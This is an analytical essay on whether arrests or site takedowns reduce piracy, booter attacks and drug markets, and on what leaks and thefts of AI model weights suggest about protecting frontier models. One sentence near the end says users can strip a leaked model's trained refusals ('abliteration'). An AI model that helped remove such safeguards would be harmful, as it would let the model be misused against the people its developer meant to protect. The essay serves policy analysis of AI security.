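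The map shows the archive server twice, under two names from different periods, so the two men who ran it each used one server fewer than the table suggests. Basamanowicz also built the map outwards from servers that the FBI was using for its investigation, so a person may look central partly because he was close to those servers. The map also leaves out direct contact between members, though brokers and leaders may do much of their work that way.

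Even if the five were central, police didn't necessarily leave the network intact. Police had identified all five, courts had convicted them, and they spent the next three years under supervision, so they may well have stopped. Basamanowicz also found that removing particular people would do little to break the network apart, perhaps because 23 of the 32 used the same main server.

### The case for arresting crackers

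Basamanowicz bases his advice to the police on his study of how groups make a release, not on this map. Almost a third of the people in his wider set of court cases were administrators or site operators, and few were crackers. He thinks police should prioritize crackers instead, because a group can keep releasing without its administrator, but a cracker is much harder to replace.

Crackers work out of sight, so he suggests that investigators watch suppliers and distributors and use them to reach the cracker. A group that loses its cracker then has to recruit a stranger, who might be a police agent.

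This is good advice for heavily protected games and professional software, but it is less convincing for films and television, where tools for removing protection are often widely available. SPARKS's main advantage was early access to discs. Police would probably have delayed its releases more by stopping wholesalers from supplying discs than by arresting whoever copied them.

The case of Voksi, a Bulgarian cracker, comes close to testing whether raids reduce supply. He had done much, if not most, of the work of breaking Denuvo, according to Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker On A Personal Mission* (2018). In 2018, Denuvo complained to the Bulgarian authorities, and police seized his computers. PCGamesN's *Denuvo takes legal action against cracker Voksi* reports that his group's website went down and that he said he could no longer do what he had done before.

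Voksi was exactly the kind of person Basamanowicz recommends targeting, but other capable crackers remained after his arrest. The group CODEX, which could break even the toughest protections, kept going until February 2022, according to TorrentFreak's *Iconic Game Cracking Group CODEX Shuts Down*. The arrest may still have given publishers extra weeks before each crack. Testing this would require comparing how long Denuvo games went uncracked before and after the arrest, and accounting for changes in Denuvo.

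Turnover among groups makes any such comparison harder. Dozens of game-cracking groups have come and gone over the years, so a few will close in the months after almost any raid, even if the raid had no effect on them.

### Can prosecution deter people who work for status?

Arrests could reduce supply further if they persuade other people to quit or never to start. Prosecutors have long claimed that they do. In 2003 a senior Justice Department official said that Buccaneer had sent "a strong deterrent message which continues to resonate" among pirates. About a year later, Operation Fastlink found more than 70 new high-level targets. Buccaneer had clearly not deterred everyone, although nobody can count the people who quit because of it.

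Goldman argued that no increase in penalties would end this kind of piracy. Members trade for ego, prestige and reputation, so as long as owners restrict access to their works, some enthusiasts will want recognition for getting around the restrictions. He suspected that harsher penalties could even encourage them, by making a release slightly more daring and impressive.

The SPARKS raids are evidence against the idea that people who work for status ignore the law. Hundreds of releases a day stopped almost at once, including in categories unrelated to the defendants. However, Goldman's claim was about heavier penalties, and he is probably right about that. In August 2020 the maximum sentence for piracy had not changed, and no court had yet sentenced anyone in the case, but arrest seemed more likely. Groups stopped when they thought police might be coming for them, and resumed as the danger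 appeared to pass.

There is much less evidence that penalties attract people. Groups enjoy breaking difficult copy protection because it lets them show skill, and the threat of a longer prison sentence gives them no such chance. The notice after the SPARKS raids was defiant, with a promise that the Scene would "thrive again", but most of its practical advice was about avoiding arrest.

If raids work by making people fear imminent arrest, frequent raids should achieve more than long sentences. But each raid takes a long time to prepare. If police needed 18 months for each operation, as the FBI did for the largest part of Fastlink, and each one eliminated eight weeks' worth of the Scene's output, as SPARKS may have done, groups would lose only about a tenth of their releases. They might also get used to the raids and pause for less time after each one.

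People also respond differently to the same threat. The Denuvo lawsuit that may have driven DenuvOwO to close did not stop its target, the cracker voices38. TorrentFreak reports that voices38 promised to continue as normal, released a crack of *Atomfall* in October and followed it with others, including *Phantom Blade Zero*. But a civil suit is a weaker test of deterrence than a criminal charge, and voices38 may believe that Denuvo can't identify them.

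Arrest may have a more lasting effect on the people police catch. Basamanowicz cites a suggestion that convicted members are unlikely to reoffend, and uses it to argue that police can change their targets without asking for harsher sentences. The claim about reoffending seems plausible for someone who is on probation and has a career to protect. Release databases can't confirm it, though, because they list the names of groups, and a convicted member could join a new group without anyone outside the Scene noticing.

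## Has action against sites and hosts worked better?

In the best-known case, closing a large file host raised legal film sales by up to 8.5%. This doesn't prove that action against sites and hosts works better than raids on release groups, because nobody seems to have measured how those raids affect sales. The effects of action against sites and hosts also tend to fade, as users often find another site within weeks. Scene output similarly recovered within five months of the SPARKS raids.

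### Film sales after Megaupload

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a service where people store large files and share the download links. The US government shut it down in January 2012. *Gone in 60 seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2013) examines whether its users then paid for films, using weekly figures from three major American studios for digital purchases and rentals between September 2011 and May 2012.

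The shutdown affected every country at once, so no unaffected country could serve as a control. Danaher and Smith therefore compared 12 countries by the share of internet users who had visited Megaupload in December 2011, according to World IP Review's *Study reports higher online film sales since Megaupload demise* (2013). If the shutdown turned pirates into customers, sales should have risen most where Megaupload had been most popular. *Gone in 60 Seconds* estimates from this pattern that the studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5% to 8.5%.

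The estimate is based on actual sales, which is rare in this field, but it covers only digital sales in about the first four months. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) cites a study that found the shutdown lowered box-office revenue for films with a narrow release, probably because fewer people saw pirated copies and recommended them.

The shutdown also frightened Megaupload's competitors. Within days, Filesonic and Fileserve stopped letting anyone except the uploader download a file, which made them useless for piracy, and many other services followed. Part of the gain in sales may have come from these changes. However, new cyberlockers entered the market faster after the shutdown than before it.

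### Where kino.to's users went

German police seized the streaming site kino.to on 8 June 2011, when it received about 79% of visits to unlicensed video streaming sites in Germany. The operation also included arrests, and courts later sentenced six of the site's managers to up to four and a half years in prison.

Aguiar and colleagues had browsing records throughout 2011 for 5,000 people in each of four countries: Germany, France, Italy and the UK. Almost nobody in France, Italy or the UK used kino.to, so people's behaviour there suggests what Germans would have done without the seizure.

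Visits to piracy sites fell by about 27% among people who had used kino.to, and would have fallen much further if nobody had switched to another site. The drop was deepest in the first five weeks, and by the end of the year total visits in Germany had almost returned to their earlier level.

Aguiar and colleagues estimate an overall reduction of 4.5% in Germany, which probably understates the fall in total visits. Their method averages percentage changes across people, and only 17% of the German sample had used kino.to that year. A 27% fall in this group and almost no change among everyone else averages to roughly 4.5%. But kino.to's users had made at least 79% of the visits, so a count of visits would give their behaviour far more weight.

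The remaining visits spread over more sites. Movie2k.to rose from about 10% of the market to 55% within four weeks. A new site, kinoX.to, then opened and immediately took 20%. Eight weeks after the seizure, movie2k.to and kinoX.to each had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. Police would then have had to close several sites instead of one to repeat the effect.

Kino.to was easy to replace because it mostly held links. A German court found that it offered at least 1.3 million links, fewer than 1% of which led to files on cyberlockers that kino.to itself owned. The other files stayed online, so a new site only had to link to them. Biddle and colleagues had thought that search was the one part of a sharing network that legal action could disable. Kino.to was mainly a search tool, and disabling it had a large effect for about a month.

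News coverage may have helped people switch. Among people who had never used kino.to, those who read an article about the seizure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. Nearly half of the articles named alternative sites, while only 11% warned that viewers could face prosecution. The 35% figure comes from just 100 readers, who may have clicked on the story because they were already looking for a piracy site.

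### Did the viewers start paying?

Aguiar and colleagues found no overall rise in Germans' visits to cinema websites, licensed video services or Amazon's DVD pages. But visits to cinema websites rose by 2.6% among people who had used kino.to and no other piracy site. They also rose among people who read news about the seizure, whether or not they had used kino.to.

This seems to contradict the Megaupload result, but both could be right. Visits to a shop's website are a poor measure of sales, and the tracking software couldn't record purchases inside the iTunes program. Digital services also had less than 4% of the German home-video market in 2011, so former pirates had few convenient legal alternatives. Megaupload also stored the files itself, so closing it removed copies, whereas closing kino.to mostly removed a list of where to find them.

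Aguiar and colleagues concluded that the seizure made society worse off by between €1.16 million and €36.74 million a week, because viewers lost free films and the study detected no gain for the industry. Their estimate counts the enjoyment of pirated films as a benefit, which studios are unlikely to accept. It also depends on the weak evidence about sales, since even a small undetected rise in industry revenue could cancel out the loss at the low end of their range.

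### Blocking one site or many

A court can also order internet providers to block a site. The site stays online and foreign visitors can still reach it, but most of the providers' customers can't without extra effort. British courts have ordered blocks of a single site and of many sites at once, and Danaher and colleagues compared the results in a 2015 working paper.

According to Aguiar and colleagues, the working paper found that use of paid streaming services increased after the wide block, but it found no sign of an increase after the block on one site. In both cases, visits to other torrent sites and cyberlockers changed little. Visits to VPN services rose, however. A VPN gets around the block by routing a user's connection through another computer, often abroad.

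A likely explanation is that a person who knows five piracy sites loses very little when a provider blocks one of them. The kino.to data support this, since people who had already used another piracy site increased their visits to such sites more than people who had relied on kino.to alone. Raids on release groups have the same problem, because one surviving group can still supply everybody. But blocking is easier to extend to many targets, because a court can order a provider to block a site's address without first finding its owners or servers.

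### Two recent seizures

In September 2025 the Alliance for Creativity and Entertainment, an antipiracy group whose members include Netflix and Disney, announced that it had helped to close a network of illegal sports streams called Streameast. The network had 80 domains and more than 1.6 billion visits in a year, but it was a copycat, according to Ars Technica's *Sting operation kills “copycat” sports piracy site with 1.6B visits last year* (2025), and people reported that they could still watch games on the original Streameast.

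The 1.6 billion visits measure the network's size, but closing it may have reduced piracy by much less than that. Displaced viewers could find the original site by searching for the network's name. If all of them did, the operation did not reduce piracy.

In January 2026 American authorities seized the domain names of three popular Bulgarian piracy sites. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Law Enforcement Assists Bulgarian Law Enforcement in Taking Down Three*, the sites received tens of millions of visits a year, and one was often among Bulgaria's ten most visited domains. These figures, too, describe traffic before the seizure. Visitors now see a banner from the authorities, but an operator who still has a site's data can reopen it under another domain name.

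In either case, a useful count of visits would include rival sites and any new addresses, because visits to the old addresses would fall to almost nothing even if every visitor had moved. It would also have to allow for VPNs, which can make a Bulgarian visitor look like a foreign one.

### Arrests and takedowns in the market for attacks

Police operations against piracy often combine arrests with seizures, which makes it hard to tell which worked. Police have tried more varied methods against "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. A month's access typically costs $10 to $20, and most customers use it to disconnect opponents from online games.

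In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted these attacks with honeypots, computers that imitate the vulnerable machines that booters misuse. Each honeypot records booters' attempts to use it. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week from June 2016 to April 2019, given the season and the upward trend, and found five periods when the count was well below that number.

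| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its section for booters after a call from an FBI agent (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close the largest booter, Webstresser, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences one of the men behind Mirai, a network of hijacked devices (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
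| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

In a later paper, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021), Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted 45 arrests in five campaigns. The three campaigns that accounted for 38 of these arrests had no significant effect on attacks. The researchers concluded that action against shared infrastructure works much better than arresting individual providers, which does little.

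Interviews with booter providers suggest why. Many small booters resell attacks from a few large ones instead of running their own servers. One provider said that 70% of his attack power came from other sites. The people who manage the large servers do tedious work for little status, and several quit after the FBI's seizures. The smaller services that depended on their servers then failed.

Most of the 38 people arrested seem to have been customers. The arrests in *Booting the Booters* add up to 38 only if they include 34 from a December 2016 operation against people who used booters. That leaves four alleged operators, two from vDOS and two from a service called LizardStresser, which is too few to show that arresting operators doesn't work.

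The table isn't clear evidence for takedowns either, since the largest fall followed a court sentence. Collier and colleagues suspect that something else disrupted the market at that time, such as large booters closing temporarily for unrelated reasons. They may be right, because they found no discussion of sentences in the booters' chat channels. This disruption also makes the effect of the FBI's seizures harder to judge. It lasted about eight weeks, until roughly the day of the seizures, so attacks were already well below the expected level.

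The seizures still had some effect. An unusual number of booters went offline in the weeks around them, and the attack totals that booters publish on their own sites fell sharply. Kopp and colleagues studied the same seizures using internet traffic records and found a smaller reduction. Collier and colleagues think it was smaller because Kopp's study covered only four months and so couldn't adjust for the season.

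The FBI made arrests alongside the seizures, and *Booting the Booters* leaves open whether a takedown needs arrests to succeed. HackForums is a clearer test of acting against a site without arrests, because the agent only had to warn the forum's owner. Booters lost their main place to advertise, and later forums failed to replace it.

### Closing drug markets

Cryptomarkets are anonymous websites where dealers mostly sell drugs. In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several of them in Operation Onymous and arrested 17 people. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets*, followed five of the largest markets, three of which the police had closed. They estimated sales from the number of customer reviews.

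Sales fell for about nine weeks, including on the two markets that police hadn't raided, and then rose well above their earlier level. Prices barely changed. Of the dealers who had worked solely on the closed markets, only 6% were selling on the two surviving markets within four weeks, and only 8% after 12 weeks. Most of these dealers seem to have left, although some may have returned under new names. Either way, the surviving markets soon had nearly as many active dealers as all five had had before the raids.

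These figures are rough because the software that copied the markets' pages often missed some of them, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on long-term trends instead of formal tests. A wider study of 39 markets, *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, formally tested the change and found 627 fewer dealers after Onymous. It found 910 fewer after the biggest market, Evolution, closed for reasons other than the police operation. The size of the market that closes may therefore matter more than whether police closed it.

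Booters and drug markets are only loosely comparable to piracy. A booter has to carry out a new attack for every order and a dealer has to post another package, so sales end when the seller stops working. A pirated film, like a leaked file of model weights, can keep circulating after its supplier has gone. Closing a booter should therefore reduce attacks more than closing a piracy site reduces piracy.

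### Why nobody can rank the two approaches

Studies of source enforcement mostly count releases. For example, according to Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, the 2014 study that Chandra cites found no significant change in the number of active groups or released files. Studies of action against sites and hosts count visits or legal sales. A 30% fall in releases can't be compared with a 30% fall in visits, because a few popular titles may account for most of the visits.

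These measures can even favour the less useful action. Suppose a game earns $10 million in its first ten weeks, including $4 million in the first two, and that piracy costs the publisher 20% of its sales whenever copies are available. A raid that delays the first pirated copy by two weeks saves 20% of $4 million, or $800,000. Closing several popular sites instead makes copies harder to find from the start, which cuts the loss from 20% to 15% of sales over the ten weeks and saves $500,000.

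The raid was worth more to the publisher. But a count of the year's releases would show no change, because the game still leaked. Visits to piracy sites would probably fall after the closures. Which action works better also depends on the product. If the game had earned only $2 million in its first two weeks, the raid would have saved $400,000 and the site closures would have been the better choice.

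A fair comparison would follow the same titles through both kinds of action. For each title, researchers would need the sale date, the date of the first pirated copy, and weekly figures for legal sales and pirated downloads. The download figures would have to include new piracy sites as they opened. Group names in the file names could show which downloads came from the Scene. Sales figures would be the hardest to get because owners rarely publish them, but some will share them with researchers, as three studios did with Danaher and Smith.

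Finding a control would also be difficult. Researchers can compare Britain with France after a British blocking order, because the order doesn't affect France, but a raid on a release group affects viewers everywhere. Researchers could instead use the Megaupload method and check whether sales rise more in countries where more people pirate. Comparing titles within one country would be less reliable, because release groups that police did not target may also stop work after a raid, as they did in 2020.

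The two kinds of action would also have to happen at around the same time. Netflix didn't reach Germany until 2014, so a viewer who lost a piracy site in 2011 had fewer legal choices than one who loses a site now. The data should cover at least a year, because the market was still changing when the kino.to study ended after six months.

Researchers would also have to record what each operation cost. The largest part of Operation Fastlink took 18 months of undercover work, while the HackForums closure followed a phone call. Even if a long investigation achieved more than one takedown, police might have achieved even more by spending the same money on several takedowns.

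## What happened when AI model weights leaked?

AI model weights have leaked to the public at least three times since 2022, and each time people kept sharing the file. No court seems to have convicted anyone for leaking weights. Prosecutors have won a conviction over secrets stolen from an AI company, but those secrets were mostly about chips and data centres. Some thefts may also never have been announced, because a company gains little by disclosing that an intruder took its model.

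### NovelAI, 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and images. Its owner, Anlatan, kept its image model's weights private, so customers could use the model only through the company's website. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the company's code repositories, and the weights soon appeared online as a torrent, along with some of the company's source code. The model was based on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, and hobbyists already had free programs that could run it. Nobody seems to have been arrested for the leak.

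The company did pursue the copies. Anlatan sent a takedown notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about pages that linked to its software. It said this was the second time it had found the same user distributing "our model and development code". *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a user post on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, quotes another notice about a shared notebook on Google Drive that allegedly distributed the leaked files.

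The post is mainly an attack on Anything V3, a free image model that the user says is connected to the leak. The user also says its publisher confessed to copyright infringement, but this is an unproven forum accusation. The post does point to a real difficulty in tracing leaked weights. Anyone can average the weights of two similar models to make a third. The new file matches neither original, so a search for exact copies of NovelAI's file would miss it.

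### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and torrents spread from there. One person proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company add a torrent link.

Meta doesn't seem to have publicly identified the leaker or taken anyone to court. If every approved researcher received an identical file, Meta couldn't have identified the leaker from the leaked copy alone. A company spokesperson defended sharing models with researchers for evaluation.

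Meta also asked hosts to remove copies. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that in one request, Meta called the upload "a copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use", which let it avoid saying which it was. The user's page went offline, and the head of Hugging Face warned others not to upload the weights, but the torrents didn't depend on those hosts.

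In a U.S. Senate (2023) letter dated 6 June, three months after the leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that the model was available without restraint. They did not ask who had posted the link. They named spam, fraud, malware and harassment as possible misuses.

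Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Experts told the outlet that the letter threatened open-source AI. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so most people had little reason left to look for the leaked weights, though they still circulated.

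### Mistral's "miqu", 2024

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan. People who tried it suspected that it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports. To start work quickly with a few customers, Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2.

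Mensch said the leaked file was quantised and watermarked. Quantising a model means rounding each weight to fewer digits, which makes the file smaller and lets the model run on cheaper machines. Rounding could erase a mark hidden in the last digits, so Mistral had either used a mark that survives rounding or added it afterwards. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark led him to the customer. It may have shown only that the model was Mistral's, and with "a few" early customers, Mistral could have found the right one by asking.

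Mistral doesn't seem to have announced any legal action against the employee or the customer. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", but he didn't demand that the file be removed. Users kept downloading the model and built others from it.

Mistral could joke about the leak because the model was old, but the model still had value. In early user tests, it matched or beat Mixtral, the company's best open-weight model, and sometimes beat Mistral Medium, which the company was selling, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 scored higher. These tests were informal and took place in the first days, when enthusiasm was high, but they suggest that some people could now run for free something close to a product Mistral charged for.

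All three leaks involved models that were much weaker than the strongest of their time or that their owners soon replaced. The owners couldn't recall the files, but these cases are little evidence of how hard a company or a government would try if the file were more dangerous.

### Later thefts

The clearest later case is a theft with no known public leak. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed in October 2026 that hackers had used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. The investigation found that they accessed payment details and, in some cases, confidential data and "partially created" AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. On 24 October an intruder got into an outside cloud provider that houses the company's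 servers and accessed tens of thousands of files.

Fireworks notified the police, but the summary names no suspect and doesn't make clear whether the hackers copied any complete set of weights. The partly built models were probably customers' own versions of existing models, since much of such a company's work is adapting models. A developer who sends weights to a hosting company has to trust the security of both that company and, apparently, its landlord.

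News reports also use "model theft" for copying a model's abilities without taking its files. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) summarises Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies used networks of accounts to extract the abilities of its model Claude. The usual method is to ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on its answers. The weights stay on the owner's computers, so laws against leaking or stealing them have little relevance.

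### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The best-known prosecution over AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account. The documents described Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists no model weights among the stolen secrets.

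While still at Google, Ding founded a company called Zhisuan in China and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said Ding had an intern scan his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count, compared with ten for trade-secret theft, but requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts.

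Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, months after he copied the files, so the judge found too little evidence that he had China's government in mind when he took them. According to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), there was also no sign that his Chinese colleagues belonged to the government or that he meant to give it the secrets. By this reasoning, someone who stole weights for his own company and only later offered them to a state might also escape conviction on the heavier charge of economic espionage.

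Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months less a day. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range under the sentencing guidelines was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a serious theft. The guidelines depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, so the low range probably means that prosecutors hadn't proved a large one. A large loss could also be hard to prove when weights are stolen, because the owner still has the file and the cost of training it isn't itself a loss.

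Ding also has to pay Google about $189,000 for its losses, plus a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

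The government then acted against companies connected to him. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, as well as the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The sanctions may freeze any American assets the companies hold and restrict their banking.

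They are based on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the government had first used that February, against a Russian broker and two companies (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)). This law could matter for stolen weights because officials can use it, without a conviction, against people abroad whom American police can't arrest.

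### xAI's lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI instead filed a civil suit in August 2025 against a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take with him to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and again, permanently, in June.

xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The amended complaint pointed to questions about Li's past projects. The judge called such questions a routine part of hiring and said that a ruling for xAI could expose any employer who asked them, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports. A lawyer quoted in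 Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. Even proof that an employee had downloaded files wouldn't be enough.

The ruling shows that the company that may benefit from a theft is much harder to hold responsible than the person who commits it. It didn't decide whether Li himself took anything.

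### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging mistake. According to SOURCE // NEWS's *Anthropic's Tumultuous Week*, the company had shipped version 2.1.88 with a source map, a file that links the compressed program customers receive to the readable code its programmers wrote. The leak didn't include Claude's weights, but it gave competitors a look at how Anthropic directs its model, and CPO Magazine warned that attackers could search the code for weaknesses.

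The leak involved no break-in or betrayal by an employee, so there was no thief to prosecute. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic sent copyright requests to GitHub, which removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. SOURCE // NEWS calls the takedown "botched", so the total may include pages that GitHub should not have removed. One programmer used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed online, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. A close translation can still infringe copyright, but proving it requires more than showing that two files match.

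A hacker obtained code from the music company Suno. Suno said it had found a limited intrusion in November 2025 that mainly exposed outdated source code. The code attracted attention because it reportedly showed how Suno had collected millions of songs for training (Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*).

### Which laws reach a leaker of weights?

An outside intruder is the easiest leaker to charge. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without permission, whatever the intruder takes, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove anything about the legal status of weights. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to open a file doesn't break this law by misusing it. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a researcher who shared LLaMA's weights after Meta sent them to him.

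Prosecutors could charge an insider with trade-secret theft. Until 2012, this offence may not have covered a system that its owner used but never sold. That year an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had taken the code of Goldman Sachs's trading system, partly because the bank had no plan to sell the system. Congress quickly extended the law to cover services, so it should protect weights that a company keeps on its own servers to answer customers' questions.

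Prosecutors could also have difficulty with two other requirements. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, and both Meta and Mistral had given theirs to outsiders. Mensch wrote that Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly", which a defence lawyer could quote to a jury. Prosecutors must also prove that the leaker meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically, though that can be the leaker himself. A person who sells weights to a rival clearly meets this test. Someone who posts them on 4chan for fun might say that he wanted attention, not money. Prosecutors could answer that he meant thousands of people to get a valuable product for nothing, but no court seems to have considered that argument in a case about weights.

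An owner can also sue for breach of contract if the leaker agreed to terms, as approved researchers normally do. A contract binds only the people who accepted it, so the owner can't use it against strangers who download the file.

### Is there copyright in weights?

No court seems to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in a model's weights. The best argument for ownership is that weights work like software. American law defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses, directly or indirectly, to bring about a result, and weights determine what a model does. The developer's staff also choose the training data and the model's design, and adjust the training until they like the result.

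The argument against copyright in the weights is that nobody writes them. Training software sets billions of numbers by repeatedly adjusting each one to reduce the model's errors, and no engineer chooses their values. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about telephone directories, the Supreme Court ruled that copyright requires some creativity, not just hard work and expense. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. Neither case was about weights, and a court could still find enough human creativity in the choices behind them. The argument seems somewhat stronger for the weights than for the program that runs them, because people usually write that program.

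Takedown notices can work without a ruling on whether copyright protects model weights. A host that promptly removes material after a copyright notice avoids liability, so most hosts comply without waiting for a court. If the user formally objects, the owner has about two weeks to sue before the host can put the file back. Few people want to fight Meta in court over a file they got from 4chan, which may be why the question remains open.

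A criminal court would have to decide whether weights have copyright. Even if they do, the 2005 offence for unreleased works covers only certain kinds of work, such as programs and films, and only if the owner expects to distribute copies commercially. A company that keeps its best model on its own servers doesn't plan to sell the file. The older offence of infringement without gain is no easier to use, because such a file, like Kibkalo's software kit, has no retail price.

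### Does secrecy survive publication?

A leaked file usually doesn't stay secret for long, but the leaker can still be guilty. The crime is copying or passing on the file while it is secret, so it doesn't matter if the file is public by the time of the trial. Cases against people who download it afterwards are harder.

In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), a former member of the Church of Scientology had posted its texts online. A federal judge held that a trade secret on the internet is effectively in the public domain, and that people who merely download it haven't stolen it, though the person who posted it may have. A California appeals court was less strict in a 2004 case about code that defeated DVD protection. It said a secret could survive a posting that was brief or obscure enough, but that this code had spread too far.

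Under this approach, an owner who gets a file removed within hours might keep trade secret protection, while one whose weights are on a popular torrent would probably lose it. LLaMA's weights were spreading that widely within days. But a weights file doesn't directly reveal the training data or the methods behind it, so those can remain trade secrets after the model is public.

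## Would prosecuting leakers and thieves protect frontier AI weights?

Prosecution could probably discourage some employees from leaking a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but it would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service. Limiting who can copy the model's weights should protect them better, because a court can't undo a leak.

### How holders of weights differ from release groups

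In some ways, prosecuting the first source suits weights better than software. A publisher sells its program to anyone who pays, so arresting one supplier leaves thousands of other possible sources. A company that keeps its model on its own or a partner's servers sells only the model's answers, so the weights can come only from the company, the partner, or someone who breaks into one of them.

The employer also knows which staff have access, and those staff are usually well paid and have careers to lose, so they should be easier to deter than a teenager on bail. But Linwei Ding had a good job at Google and took its chip secrets anyway, and his sentence of just under a year may not deter someone who expects to found a valuable company.

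No known community competes to release weights either, or gives employees a reputation for leaking them. This removes a motive, but it also removes the police's best way to find leakers. The FBI used an informant and Pirates with Attitudes' server to find the Intel and Microsoft employees who had helped the group. If an employee uploads a model alone, agents have no group to infiltrate and no partner who might cooperate, so they would depend mostly on the company's records.

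A weights file also needs no cracker. Users can remove the refusals its developer trained into it, a process that CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* calls "abliteration". Once the file is out, prosecutors can't delay its use by arresting a scarce specialist.

The most important difference is that software suppliers leak repeatedly, whereas someone who leaks a frontier model may never leak another. Arresting prolific suppliers, such as DrinkOrDie's Nathan Hunt, probably prevented many more releases. But the first leak of a model causes most of the harm, so an arrest protects weights mainly by deterring other potential leakers. The Scene's quick recovery after the SPARKS raids suggests that this deterrent effect can fade within months.

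The threat of arrest deters governments even less. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and none of them seems to have faced trial. A rare exception is Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who travelled to Belgium in 2018 and was extradited to the United States. A court sentenced him to 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets, but he went home in a prisoner exchange two years later.

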